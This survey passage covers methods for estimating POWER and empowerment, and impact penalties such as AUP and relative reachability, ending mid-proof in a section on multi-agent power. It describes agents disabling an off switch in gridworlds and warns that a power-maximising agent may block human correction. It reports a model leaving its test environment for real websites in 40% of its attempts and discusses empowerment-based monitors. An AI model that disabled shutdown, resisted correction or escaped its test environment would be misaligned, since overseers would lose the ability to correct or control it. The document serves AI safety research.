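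A better approach is to estimate the difference directly, using the same sampled reward functions for both cells. The smoothness result holds for each reward function separately, so every sampled difference lies between −0.01 and 0.01. Hoeffding's inequality depends on the square of this range, and about 740 reward functions are now enough for an error of 0.001. The method works because a reward function with many high rewards raises the values of both cells by almost the same amount, and subtraction removes what they share. It also costs nothing extra, since value iteration computes all states' values at once. (The values themselves must then be accurate to well below 0.001, which means more rounds.)

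Value iteration needs a table entry for every state, and pairing the samples doesn't reduce the number of states. A 220-cell grid with one movable box has 48,180 combinations of agent and box positions, and with three distinguishable boxes it has about 2.3 billion. Value iteration also needs the transition function, which an agent that learns from experience doesn't have.

### Reusing what the agent has learned

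A goal-conditioned network doesn't require such a table. One could estimate POWER at a state by averaging the network's output for that state over many goals, but no one seems to have published an estimate made this way.

Such an average would also differ from POWER with uniform IID rewards, because one can't add up the optimal values of single goals. Suppose an agent can settle in either of two end states, with γ = 0.9. If only one of them has a reward of 1, the optimal value is 9. If both do, the optimal value is still 9, not 18, because the agent can't be in both.

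Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method that handles a wider range of reward functions. Each state has a list of features φ, and a reward function is a weighted sum of them, R(s) = φ(s)·w. For a fixed policy, the successor features of a state are the expected discounted totals of these features:

ψ(s) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …], starting from s₀ = s

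The value of the policy is then ψ(s)·w. If every state has its own feature, ψ is the visit distribution; with fewer features, ψ is a compressed version of that distribution. Once an agent has learned ψ for a policy, evaluating that policy under a new reward function takes one dot product.

This gives the value of a known policy, but POWER depends on the value of the best policy. Barreto and colleagues approximate the best policy with generalised policy improvement. The agent keeps a library of policies. Given a new reward function, it calculates how much reward it would collect by taking each available action and then following whichever library policy does best from there. It takes the action with the highest total, and repeats this in every state. The resulting policy does at least as well as every policy in the library and can do better than all of them.

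An example is the lower right state at γ = 0.9, with a library of two policies. One goes to the lower right state and stays there, and the other alternates between the two right-hand states. Using the better of the two for each reward function gives an average that corresponds to a POWER of 0.588, which is also the exact POWER of the lower left state, where only these two patterns are available. But when upper right has the higher reward, generalised policy improvement produces a policy that takes the loop once the agent is there, which neither library policy does. The improved policy is optimal for every reward function in this example, so averaging the rewards it collects gives the correct POWER of 0.667.

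In general, both averages are lower bounds on POWER, because no policy can do better than an optimal one. But lower bounds don't show which state has more POWER. If the only known policy on the right-hand side is to stay at lower right, that state scores 0.5, less than lower left. The score then mostly reflects what the agent has learned, which is closer to suboptimal POWER. Using successor features to estimate POWER appears to be only a possibility so far.

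### One representation for all rewards

Successor features work only for rewards that the chosen features can express. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) proposed the forward-backward representation, a method that learns the features and the policies together, before anyone specifies a reward.

It uses two networks, F and B, and a family of policies with one policy π for each vector z. Training adjusts the networks so that

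F(s, a, z)·B(x) ≈ the discounted number of visits to x after taking action a in s and then following the policy for z

Given a reward function, one computes a vector that summarises it:

z = R(x₁)B(x₁) + R(x₂)B(x₂) + …

In practice, one estimates this sum from sampled states. The dot product F(s, a, z)·z adds up each state's expected visits multiplied by its reward, so it estimates the value of taking action a and then following the policy for z. By definition, that policy always takes the action with the highest estimate. If the networks are exact, no single change of action can improve the policy, so it is optimal in a Markov decision process. This is the idea behind Touati and Ollivier's result that perfect training gives optimal policies for every reward function.

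Training can't be perfect if the vectors have fewer numbers than the environment has states. With eight states, for example, a policy's visit distributions from all starting states form a matrix of rank eight, which vectors of fewer than eight numbers can't reproduce exactly. Large environments have too many states for the vectors to match, so some loss is unavoidable.

*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) tested forward-backward representations and successor features in the zero-shot setting, where an agent gets a new reward function and must act well with no further learning or planning. On standard simulated tasks with good recorded data, forward-backward representations reached 85% of the performance of agents trained with the task's reward. The performance of successor features depended heavily on the choice of features. One mathematically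 derived set, based on eigenfunctions of the Laplacian, did well, while several sets of learned features gave inconsistent results.

For POWER, these networks could replace the slow step of the Monte Carlo method, though this too appears to be untried. One would draw a reward function, compute its z, take the highest value of F(s, a, z)·z over the actions, and then subtract, rescale and average as before. Each of the 18,400 reward functions would need only a few network evaluations per state instead of hundreds of rounds of value iteration.

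*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) uses the term "behavioral foundation model" for an agent that trains without rewards and can then act approximately optimally for a broad family of reward functions. According to *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026), researchers have scaled these models to control humanoid robots. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) found that a simpler way to learn state features, by predicting how they change from one step to the next, is competitive if a penalty keeps the features from becoming too similar to each other.

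Some of the newer methods would be less suitable for estimating POWER, even if they choose actions just as well. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) introduces a "one-step" version, in which F and B describe what happens if the agent takes one action and then behaves like whoever collected the data. This simplifies the training target but changes what the values mean. Suppose the data come from an agent that moved at random between the two right-hand states. At γ = 0.9, the values for lower right would average 0.1 × 2/3 + 0.9 × 1/2, or about 0.517, because the agent chooses only its next state. A policy that takes the highest-valued action at every step would still be optimal here and earn 0.667 on average. Estimating POWER would therefore require running the policy and recording its rewards instead of reading off the network's values.

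*ABI* (2026) extends this kind of prediction from single actions to longer sequences. With ten freely chosen actions followed by random behaviour, the same calculation gives 0.609, which is closer but still too low.

### Errors in learned estimates

More samples don't correct a network's mistakes. If its policies are poor, they will collect less reward than the optimum and the estimate will be too low. A shortfall of 15% everywhere would not change the ranking of states. But a network is likely to do worse where it has little data, so a state may rank low only because the agent that collected the data seldom went there.

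When the estimate takes the largest of the network's values, noise in those values biases it upward instead. Consider a state with four actions that all lead to the terminal state, so that its true POWER is 0.5. Suppose the network's value for each action, on the scale of POWER, is too high or too low by 0.1 with equal probability. The largest of the four is 0.6 unless all four errors are negative, so the estimate averages 0.5875. With two actions it would average 0.55. Adding useless actions therefore raises the estimate, which looks the same as a real increase in options. Using the network only to choose a policy, and then averaging the rewards from fresh simulated runs of that policy, avoids this bias. The result is again a lower bound, apart from sampling error.

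The goals used to train the network may also differ from the goals one wants to average over. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows the set of reward functions to include either all possible ones or only those of interest. This choice affects POWER even if every value is estimated correctly. Suppose a building has two wings of equal size, with no way to cross between them. If 90% of the recorded data come from the left wing and the researcher draws goals from the data, positions on the left will appear useful for nine times as many goals as positions on the right. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) studies how to choose training tasks, but tasks that produce good policies need not follow the distribution in the definition of POWER.

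Reweighting the goals would correct the average in the two-wing building, though the values for rarely seen goals would probably be less accurate. Uniform IID rewards are harder to handle. If a million states each have an independent reward, a vector of a hundred numbers can't encode which state has the highest. The network would in effect respond to a smoothed version of the reward function, which has fewer isolated high rewards for the agent to find.

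Poor policies lower the estimate and noise raises it, so a plausible number may result from two errors that cancel. A sensible first test would be an environment with known values. If an estimator can't reproduce 0.5 for the terminal state, 0.588 for lower left and 0.667 for lower right at γ = 0.9, there is little reason to trust it in a larger environment.

### Estimating empowerment

Empowerment might serve as a substitute for POWER because it needs no reward functions, but even a perfect estimate of it might reveal little about POWER. Turner conjectures that empowerment gives a lower bound on POWER in deterministic environments with a terminal state. The idea is that the agent can at least choose the best of the states reachable after exactly t steps, and can expect an average reward at other times. But this bound can be weak. For the lower right state at γ = 0.9, it is at most 0.517.

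Computing empowerment is also hard. The standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, gives each sequence of actions a weight and repeatedly raises the weights of sequences with distinctive outcomes. Its running time grows with the number of sequences times the square of the number of states. With five actions, five steps and 400 states, that product is 3,125 × 160,000, or 500 million. If the agent instead sees a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible images, too many to enumerate.

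Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, replaced this enumeration with neural networks. One network, the decoder, sees where the agent started and ended and predicts which actions it took. The better the predictions, the more the outcome reveals about the actions. Formally,

I(A; S) ≥ H(A) + E[log q(A | start, end)]

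where q is the probability that the decoder gives to the actual actions. The two sides are equal if the decoder's probabilities are correct.

The two buttons that light the wrong lamp one time in ten have an empowerment of 0.53 bits. A decoder that assigns 90% probability to the matching button recovers this number. An overconfident decoder that assigns it 99% yields 0.32 bits, and one that always assigns 50% yields zero. A poor decoder can therefore make an agent appear less empowered than it is.

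A second network learns which action sequences to try, and a further output is fitted by regression to predict empowerment directly from the state. Because it is fitted this way, the prediction is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on empowerment.

Mohamed and Rezende compared their estimates with exact values in rooms and mazes with at most 400 states, using five-step sequences and images as input. In a two-room environment, the correlation was 1.00 to two decimal places, with an R² of 0.90. The estimates evidently ranked positions almost perfectly but did not match the exact values quite as well. There were no exact values to check against in larger environments with flowing lava or a predator, but the agent blocked the lava or escaped the predator, as one would expect if the estimates were good.

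*Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019) points out that a lower bound on mutual information that holds with high confidence for any distribution requires exponentially many samples. Methods that use fewer samples have to rely on the networks fitting the environment well.

### Contrastive estimates

Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, wanted an AI assistant to increase a person's empowerment without working out the person's goal. They measured what they call effective empowerment, which is the information that the person's current action carries about a future state, given how the person actually behaves. The future state is a random number of steps ahead, and γ determines how far ahead it tends to be.

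Effective empowerment measures the control an agent exercises rather than all the control it could exercise. Unlike ordinary empowerment, it is zero for an agent that always takes the same action in a given state, however many alternatives the agent has, because the action then gives no information beyond what the state gives.

The estimator is contrastive, meaning that it learns to tell real pairs from false ones. One set of networks sees a state and an action and learns to pick out the future state that really followed from a batch of alternatives. Another does the same without seeing the action. The difference between their scores approximates

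log [P(future state | state, action) / P(future state | state)]

plus a constant. The average of this logarithm is the information in the action. The constant doesn't affect which behaviour maximises empowerment, so Myers and colleagues could ignore it. Anyone who wants to know how much empowerment an agent has can't.

They also prove that, for γ close enough to 1, the square root of effective empowerment is at most a constant times the person's average reward over many reward functions. High empowerment therefore guarantees a minimum average reward, but low empowerment doesn't rule out a high average reward. The proof assumes that rewards follow a particular uniform distribution, that the person can reach every state, and that the person chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability.

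The experiments tested how useful the assistant was and did not compare the estimates with exact values. In the cooking game Overcooked, the researchers measured the reward when the assistant helped a simulated person in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Contrastive estimate | Earlier empowerment method | Inferring the person's reward | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 36.7 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
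| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 5.1 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

The earlier method, which estimates empowerment from the spread of final states in random simulations, did worse than random assistance in all three. An assistant that pursues empowerment can therefore still get in the way if its estimate is bad.

### Language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) adapts the contrastive method to agents that read and write text. Methods that count outcomes have trouble with text because different strings can describe the same state, such as "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2". The paper's system, EELMA, first uses a pretrained language model to turn each text into a vector, so that descriptions with the same meaning get similar vectors.

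EELMA was tested in a 5×5 grid and in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle whose four disks have 81 possible positions. Both are small enough for direct counting, and EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.80 and 0.94 with the direct ones. When the descriptions were paraphrased, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits in the grid and 0.13 in the puzzle, compared with 0.30 and 0.44 for counting. An error of 0.13 bits is still large, since the agents averaged only 0.29 bits in a separate test on the same puzzle.

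Song and colleagues propose effective empowerment as a measure of general capability that doesn't require a benchmark with goals. In a grid with movable boxes, agents that reasoned in writing before acting scored 0.19 bits, compared with 0.01 bits for agents that did not. The agents that reasoned also earned more reward.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on the web-browsing benchmark WebArena. Empowerment correlated strongly with reward in three of the four kinds of website, but the rank correlation across all 16 pairs of model and website type was only 0.39. The reward was discounted, so slower successes counted for less. On Reddit tasks, o3 succeeded slightly more often than GPT-4o (17% against 14%), but it took longer and had lower empowerment (0.39 bits against 0.71).

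High scores did not always reflect competence. Qwen scored fairly high on the Reddit tasks partly because it went to real websites outside the test environment in 40% of its attempts. On the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.74. On the retail tasks, which all the models nearly always failed, empowerment fell with model size. The smaller models invented many invalid commands, which produced a variety of error messages. The measure counts this as control because an action that reliably produces a particular error message carries information about the future.

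EELMA does not receive the agents' goals, but the goals still affect its estimates. The researchers gave the agents many different tasks so that their behaviour would vary. An agent that pursued a single goal and never varied its actions would have an effective empowerment of zero, even if it was very good at reaching that goal.

The experiment most relevant to concerns about power-seeking involved a website's administration panel. An agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and enter them to log in. GPT-4o with a memory of one previous step succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. True effective empowerment can't be negative, so the negative estimate reflects the estimator's bias. The difference between valid and invalid entries was clear for passwords but not statistically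 significant for usernames, where only 22 entries were invalid.

Song and colleagues suggest that such estimates could help detect agents that gain unauthorized access, without anyone listing the suspicious actions in advance. The password result supports this, since no reward in the experiment marked the login as important. But a monitor would also have to ignore harmless actions with high scores, and on the retail tasks the weakest models' invalid commands would have triggered false alarms.

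## Tracking a few auxiliary goals to limit side effects

An accurate estimate of POWER can require thousands of reward functions. Researchers who study side effects have used only thirty, five or even one. They want to stop an agent from doing lasting damage that its designer forgot to forbid.

A robot rewarded only for crossing a room has no reason to avoid breaking a vase in its path. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but nobody can list everything that might go wrong. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats reward design as a repeated game in which designers supply a reward function, watch the agent and correct their mistakes. If a factory robot goes to the wrong place, the designers can redirect it, but fixing the reward function won't repair an expensive machine the robot broke on the way.

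Nobody knows in advance what the corrected reward function will be. Turner and his co-authors therefore propose attainable utility preservation (AUP), which keeps the agent able to pursue a set of other reward functions, in the hope that it will also stay able to pursue the corrected one.

### The penalty

Besides its ordinary reward function R, the agent has auxiliary reward functions R₁ to Rₙ, which track what it could achieve but don't set its task. For each of them, Qᵢ(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then pursuing Rᵢ as well as possible. The agent also needs an action ∅, called the no-op, which means doing nothing. The penalty adds up how far an action moves each attainable value from what it would be after the no-op:

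Penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)|

The agent then maximises

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where λ is zero or more and sets how cautious the agent is. Scale(s) is usually Q₁(s, ∅) + … + Qₙ(s, ∅), the total the agent could attain after doing nothing. Dividing by it ensures that multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten makes no difference.

Suppose a robot stands on a charging pad two cells from its goal, with a vase on the cell in between. The straight route takes two moves and breaks the vase, while the detour takes four. The robot earns 1 on arrival, and γ = 0.9. One auxiliary reward function gives 1 for every step the vase is intact, and the other gives 1 for every step the robot spends on the pad.

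| First move | Attainable value, vase | Attainable value, pad | Penalty | Penalty / Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Step aside | 10 | 9.1 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| Walk into the vase | 1 | 9.1 | 9.9 | 0.495 |

Leaving the pad incurs a small penalty because the robot can step back onto it, but it can't put the broken vase back together. Without a penalty, the straight route is worth 0.90 and the detour 0.73. At λ = 0.67, with the penalties for all later moves included, the straight route is worth 0.51 and the detour 0.63, so the robot takes the detour. If λ is below about 0.39, it breaks the vase.

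### Why a few goals might stand for many

In this example, one of the auxiliary goals is about the vase. In their experiments, Turner and colleagues instead gave every state a random auxiliary reward between 0 and 1, so the auxiliary goals contained no information about what to protect. They conjectured that a state's optimal values under many reward functions are correlated. If so, an agent that preserves its ability to pursue a few unrelated goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one. Turner said on AXRP that in 2019 he had no formal explanation for this, and he began his work on power to find one.

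The conjecture can't hold in every environment. On the ring of eight cells described earlier, a cell that is nearer to some goals is further from others, and the values for the eight possible goals add up to the same total in every cell. The average correlation between two different goals is therefore −1/7. Positive correlations are more likely where the agent can make moves it can't undo, because a dead end is worse than the alternatives for many goals at once.

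A few random goals can be enough to detect a large, irreversible loss of options, even if none of them resembles the true goal. Suppose a far-sighted agent can settle in any of a large number of states with IID rewards, and some action permanently cuts off half of them. Under a random reward function, the best state is in the lost half with probability 1/2, in which case the attainable value falls. With five random reward functions, the probability that at least one value falls is 1 − 1/32, or about 97%. If the action cuts off only 1% of the states, that probability is about 5%.

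### Relative reachability

AUP built on a measure that uses states instead of reward functions. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state y from state x as γᴺ, where N is the number of steps on the quickest route. (If chance plays a part, they take the expected value.) The penalty in state s is the average loss of reachability compared with a baseline state s′, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

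d(s, s′) = average over all states y of max(reachability of y from s′ − reachability of y from s, 0)

Earlier methods penalised an agent for making its starting state unreachable. That penalty reaches its maximum after one broken vase, so it is no larger for breaking a hundred. It also fails when the task requires an irreversible step. In one gridworld, the agent has to push a box out of its way and can't restore the original arrangement whichever way it pushes. Under the older penalty, the agent took the shortest path and pushed the box permanently into a corner, while under relative reachability it pushed the box sideways, which leaves more states reachable.

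AUP includes this kind of measure as a special case, with one auxiliary reward function for each state. The agent then needs a value for every pair of states, which is about 2.3 billion pairs in the 220-cell grid with one movable box.

### Tests in small gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP and several variants in five gridworlds. The standard setting used 30 random auxiliary reward functions, λ = 0.67 and γ = 0.996. The full version of AUP avoided the side effect in all five.

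| Gridworld | Side effect to avoid | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | No penalty |
| Damage | Bumping into a pacing person | No penalty |
| Correction | Disabling the off switch | No penalty; AUP without lookahead; starting-state baseline; penalty on losses only; relative reachability |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then putting it back | Never-acted baseline; relative reachability |
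| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Starting-state baseline |

Most of the failures come from the baseline. If the agent compares the world with its starting state, it has a reason to prevent changes that would have happened without it, so it stops the pallet. If it compares the world with one in which it never acted, the rescued vase counts as a difference, because in that world the vase fell off the belt and broke. The agent therefore collects its reward for the rescue and then puts the vase back to remove the difference. Full AUP avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing from the current state.

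The method also needs to look ahead more than one step. In Correction, the agent is shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps. After one step of doing nothing, it could still disable the switch on the next, so disabling it immediately hardly changes the auxiliary values and the penalty is at most 1. If disabling the switch is instead compared with actual shutdown, the value of an auxiliary goal of staying on rises by 1/(1−γ), or 250. The full version therefore simulates the action followed by inaction up to step nine, and compares the result with inaction throughout.

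In Options, five auxiliary reward functions were enough. Turner and colleagues took this as support for the correlation conjecture, because if it were false, they would expect to need an enormous number of draws to find a function that resembled the true goal. But once a crate is stuck in a corner, the agent can't reach any state in which the crate is somewhere else, so five random goals would probably be enough to detect the loss even if the conjecture were false. Turner and colleagues also expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it had the same baseline and penalised gains as well as losses. The tests are therefore better evidence for those two design choices than for random goals.

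### SafeLife

In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Wainwright and Eckersley introduced a much larger test for side effects. They wrote that relative reachability and AUP both needed more research before they could be applied to large, changing environments. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid come alive or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent walks through this world creating and destroying cells, and it can disturb a moving pattern just by coming near.

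*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. The agent earned reward for creating grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones. The task reward ignored green cells, and the side-effect score measured how much their final arrangement differed from what it would have been without the agent.

With billions of states, an agent can't learn values for a reward function that gives each state its own random number. The researchers therefore let the agent explore at random for 100,000 steps and trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input, to reduce each observation to a single number. This number was the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning values for this reward, then trained on the task with the penalty. The researchers compared it with PPO, a standard learning algorithm,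 trained without a penalty.

| Task | AUP's side effects relative to PPO's | AUP's reward relative to PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells (easy) | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Create grey cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A cruder penalty on every cell that differed from its initial state prevented more side effects than AUP on two of the three static tasks, but the agent earned less reward. On the last task, where the world changes by itself, the agent with this penalty usually earned no reward.

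These results vary between sets of levels. In a separate series of runs on the easy task, AUP with its default settings earned 98% of PPO's reward and caused just over half as many side effects. It still caused fewer side effects than PPO when every episode used a new level.

Turner and colleagues also tried two, four and eight auxiliary reward functions, and were surprised that more than two worked poorly. They suspected that destroying patterns lowers the value of most goals, so any one goal is enough to detect it. But their default autoencoder produces only one number per observation. If all the auxiliary rewards came from the same autoencoder, as the description suggests, the extra ones were rescaled copies of the first, and the experiment didn't test eight different goals.

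It is also unclear whether any random goal would work. A version that replaced the autoencoder with a random projection of the image helped little on three of the tasks. For the fourth, the paper first lists this version among the worst but then reports that it matched AUP's reward with 48% fewer side effects than PPO. The autoencoder's training uses no information about the task, but it does fit the autoencoder to regularities in the agent's observations.

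### Keeping future tasks possible

Instead of penalising lost options, a designer can reward the agent for the options it keeps. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, assume that the agent will get another task in the same environment once it has finished the current one. Each possible future task is to reach one particular state. The agent earns extra reward in proportion to

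F(1)V₁(s) + F(2)V₂(s) + …

where F(i) is the probability of future task i and Vᵢ(s) is its optimal value from the agent's current state. This is an average optimal value, so the agent is in effect rewarded for power. In a gridworld with a sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer, who eats it. The agent took the dish off the belt, because tasks that involved the dish would otherwise have become impossible.

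The agent has a strong incentive to interfere. Suppose the world will change permanently from state A to state B unless the agent prevents it. The agent gains by preventing the change whenever F(A) > (1−γ)F(B). At γ = 0.99, it interferes unless B is at least a hundred times as likely as A to be the next goal.

Turner's dissertation arrives at much the same incentive by asking how an agent should act before it learns its true reward function. If it has a fixed probability p of learning it at each step, the best policy maximises

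(1−p) × average reward + p × average optimal value

with a discount rate of (1−p)γ. Turner warns that an agent that maximises its own POWER in an environment it shares with people may prevent them from correcting it.

To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues count a future task only to the extent that it would have been possible by default. If a goal is n steps from the agent's present state and m steps from the state the agent would be in had it done nothing since the start, the task is worth the smaller of γⁿ and γᵐ. The agent then gets no extra reward for saving the sushi. They prove that in deterministic environments, following the default is optimal for an agent with no current task. In such environments, the reward also creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

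The exact version of this method avoided both interference and side effects in four gridworlds. It ran out of memory on a larger puzzle with three boxes, so the researchers used a goal-conditioned network to estimate the values. The agent then caused 1.04 side effects per episode in that puzzle, compared with 3 for an agent with no extra reward. In the restaurant, the network version interfered 0.05 times per episode when it used the default as a filter and 0.64 times when it didn't.

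### Losses, gains and power

Relative reachability penalises an agent only for losses in what it can do, while AUP also penalises gains. The penalty on gains makes AUP agents accept shutdown. If the agent will be switched off by default, disabling the switch raises its value for almost every goal, so a penalty on losses is zero. Krakovna and colleagues found the same in their own tests with the never-acted baseline, where agents penalised only for losses disabled the off switch and agents penalised for any change did not. They add that penalising gains can also hinder improvements that people want.

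Penalizing only gains in auxiliary value would be closer to penalizing power, but it wouldn't protect the vase. When the robot walks into the vase, neither auxiliary value rises, so the penalty would be zero. AUP therefore has to penalize losses to protect objects and gains to limit power.

Even a penalty that counts only gains differs from a penalty on POWER if it is calculated separately for each goal. On the ring of eight cells, a step to the next cell raises the agent's value for four goals and lowers it for the other four. The average size of these changes is 0.086 at γ = 0.9, so AUP penalises the move, and counting only the gains still gives 0.043. But the average value stays the same, so a penalty on a rise in POWER would be zero. This is an advantage for limiting power, because the agent isn't penalised for merely moving about. It would be a drawback for limiting side effects, since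 an agent could destroy one set of options without penalty as long as it created an equally good set for other goals.

On AXRP, Turner said that the greatest loss from a very capable system would come from its taking power, not from broken vases. He suggested penalising large increases in the agent's ability to pursue its own main goal, while leaving it free to carry out the task. He leaned towards thinking there was no clean way to do this.

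### When doing nothing is a poor standard

All these methods depend on what would happen if the agent did nothing. If the agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, an agent that compares its actions with a crash has no incentive to avoid spilling coffee in the car. "Follow the road" would be a better default, but a designer would have to choose a new one for every task.

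Comparing each action with inaction from the present state also removes the agent's incentive to clean up after its earlier actions. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open a door to go to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. A lookahead penalty applies when the agent opens the door, whether or not it later closes it. Once the door is open, inaction leads to a broken vase, so leaving the door open adds no penalty. Turner noted on AXRP that closing the door would incur a second penalty, because saving the vase changes the auxiliary values again.

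An agent that compares the world with one in which it never acted would close the door, but the same comparison makes it put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Filan, the host, gave a more drastic example, in which an agent cures cancer and then kills as many people as the disease would have. The penalty alone doesn't distinguish undoing the unwanted effects of opening a door, which is good, from undoing the purpose of the task, which is bad. Krakovna and colleagues propose leaving that distinction to the task reward. If the agent earns reward at every step on which the vase is safe, instead of once for the rescue, it has a reason not to put the vase back.

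### Goals that nobody has

AUP measures the agent's abilities, but a broken vase matters because of what its owner can no longer do. Turner answered on AXRP that if people can still correct the agent, and the agent can still do the right thing, then its abilities limit how badly things can turn out for them. He accepted that an agent's ability to achieve a goal doesn't always measure a person's ability to achieve it. His argument also assumes that people can still control the agent, which is partly what a safety measure is meant to protect.

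Random goals also give every state equal importance, which is a weakness. Suppose each state records whether a vase is intact and whether the floor has a scratch. Breaking the vase permanently removes half of the reachable states, and so does scratching the floor, so with an independent reward for every state, the expected penalties are about the same. The values also don't reflect harmful effects that are too far away to affect the agent's own options, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge.

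A designer could choose the auxiliary goals more carefully. Turner and colleagues suggest training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and using the values it has learned as the auxiliary set for a more ambitious task. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning from human feedback how much each state matters. Both methods would probably make the penalty more relevant, but they require some information about human preferences, which random goals were supposed to make unnecessary.

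By 2021 Turner no longer had much hope that such penalties would make very advanced AI safe. He said on AXRP that if λ controlled how much impact an AI system was allowed to have, competing firms would each be tempted to allow a little more, and one of them would probably allow too much.

### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adapts AUP to agents that can't observe the full state of the world. Such an agent has a belief b, which assigns a probability to each state, and its action leads to a new belief b′. With k auxiliary functions u₁ to uₖ, each between 0 and 1, the penalty is

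(1/k) × (|E_b[u₁] − E_b′[u₁]| + … + |E_b[uₖ] − E_b′[uₖ]|)

If an action lowers the probability that the off switch works from 0.9 to 0.6, and two other auxiliary functions keep their expected values, the penalty is 0.1. Unlike in AUP, these functions score the state itself, not what the agent could attain from it. Averaging over beliefs can also hide an effect. Suppose the agent gives the switch a 50% chance of working, and an action would break a working switch but repair a broken one. The probability stays at 50%, so the penalty for the off-switch function is zero.

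The impact penalty ranks fourth among five objectives, below deferring to humans, keeping the off switch usable and telling the truth, and above the task itself. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game an optimal agent with suitable weights satisfies all four safety objectives. But the first objective already rewards the agent for waiting for approval and penalises both alternatives, so we can't learn much from this result about how well the penalty works.

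A second theorem covers several rounds and imperfectly learned objectives, but its assumptions are very restrictive. One safety margin, which is always smaller than the fourth weight, must exceed 2γ/(1−γ) times a sum that includes the first four weights. Since the fourth weight is the smallest of these, this is possible only if γ is below 1/9, so the agent must care little about anything beyond the next step. Even at γ = 0.1, the bound on the probability of failure over ten rounds multiplies the learning error by about 1.1 billion. Nayebi also notes that current methods of estimating the penalty for language models work for interactions as long as a chat, and that agents that use tools for hours will need richer training data.

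*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of AUP's penalty but replaces the attainable values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller AI models. The method also adjusts λ automatically after each good or bad outcome.

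## Power when several agents act

An AI system could keep all its options open while taking away people's options. POWER wouldn't measure that loss, because a single-agent model treats people only as part of the transition function. Determining whether one agent gains power at another's expense requires measuring the power of each in the same situation.

How well one agent can do depends on what the others do, which complicates the obvious approach of calculating each agent's optimal value separately. Suppose Ana and Ben each decide, without consulting the other, whether to go to a concert or a football match. If both go to the concert, Ana gets 2 and Ben gets 1. If both go to the match, Ana gets 1 and Ben gets 2. If they go to different places, both get 0.

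Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies such that no player can do better by changing only her own. This game has three. Both players can go to the concert, both can go to the match, or each can go to their own favourite two times in three. Ana's value is 2, 1 or 0.67, and the rules of the game don't determine which of these is the optimal value of her position. One could instead assume that the others always do whatever is worst for her, but then a person surrounded by helpful colleagues would count as almost powerless.

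### A definition for one-shot games

In a 2021 project supervised by Turner, Jacob Stavrianos dealt with the problem by making the other players' behaviour an input to the definition. He used Bayesian games, in which each player first receives a random type that determines what she wants. Everyone knows how likely each combination of types is. All players then act at the same time. A strategy σᵢ tells player i how to act for each type she might have, and it can include choosing between actions at random.

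Let fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) be the reward that player i can expect from action aᵢ if her type is tᵢ and the others follow their strategies σ₋ᵢ. Her POWER is

POWER(i, σ) = E[max over aᵢ of fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)]

where the average is over her possible types. As in the single-agent case, the maximum is inside the average. Her own strategy doesn't appear on the right-hand side. If she starts to play better, her own POWER stays the same, but the POWER of the others may change.

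Stavrianos proved a theorem about constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards add up to the same number c whatever happens. The players' POWER then adds up to at least c, and it adds up to exactly c if and only if they are in a Nash equilibrium. The proof is short:

1. For each type, a player's best action earns at least as much as the mixture of actions that her strategy actually prescribes.
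2. Averaged over types, her POWER is therefore at least the reward she can expect under the current strategies.
3. Added up over all players, these expected rewards come to c, so total POWER is at least c.
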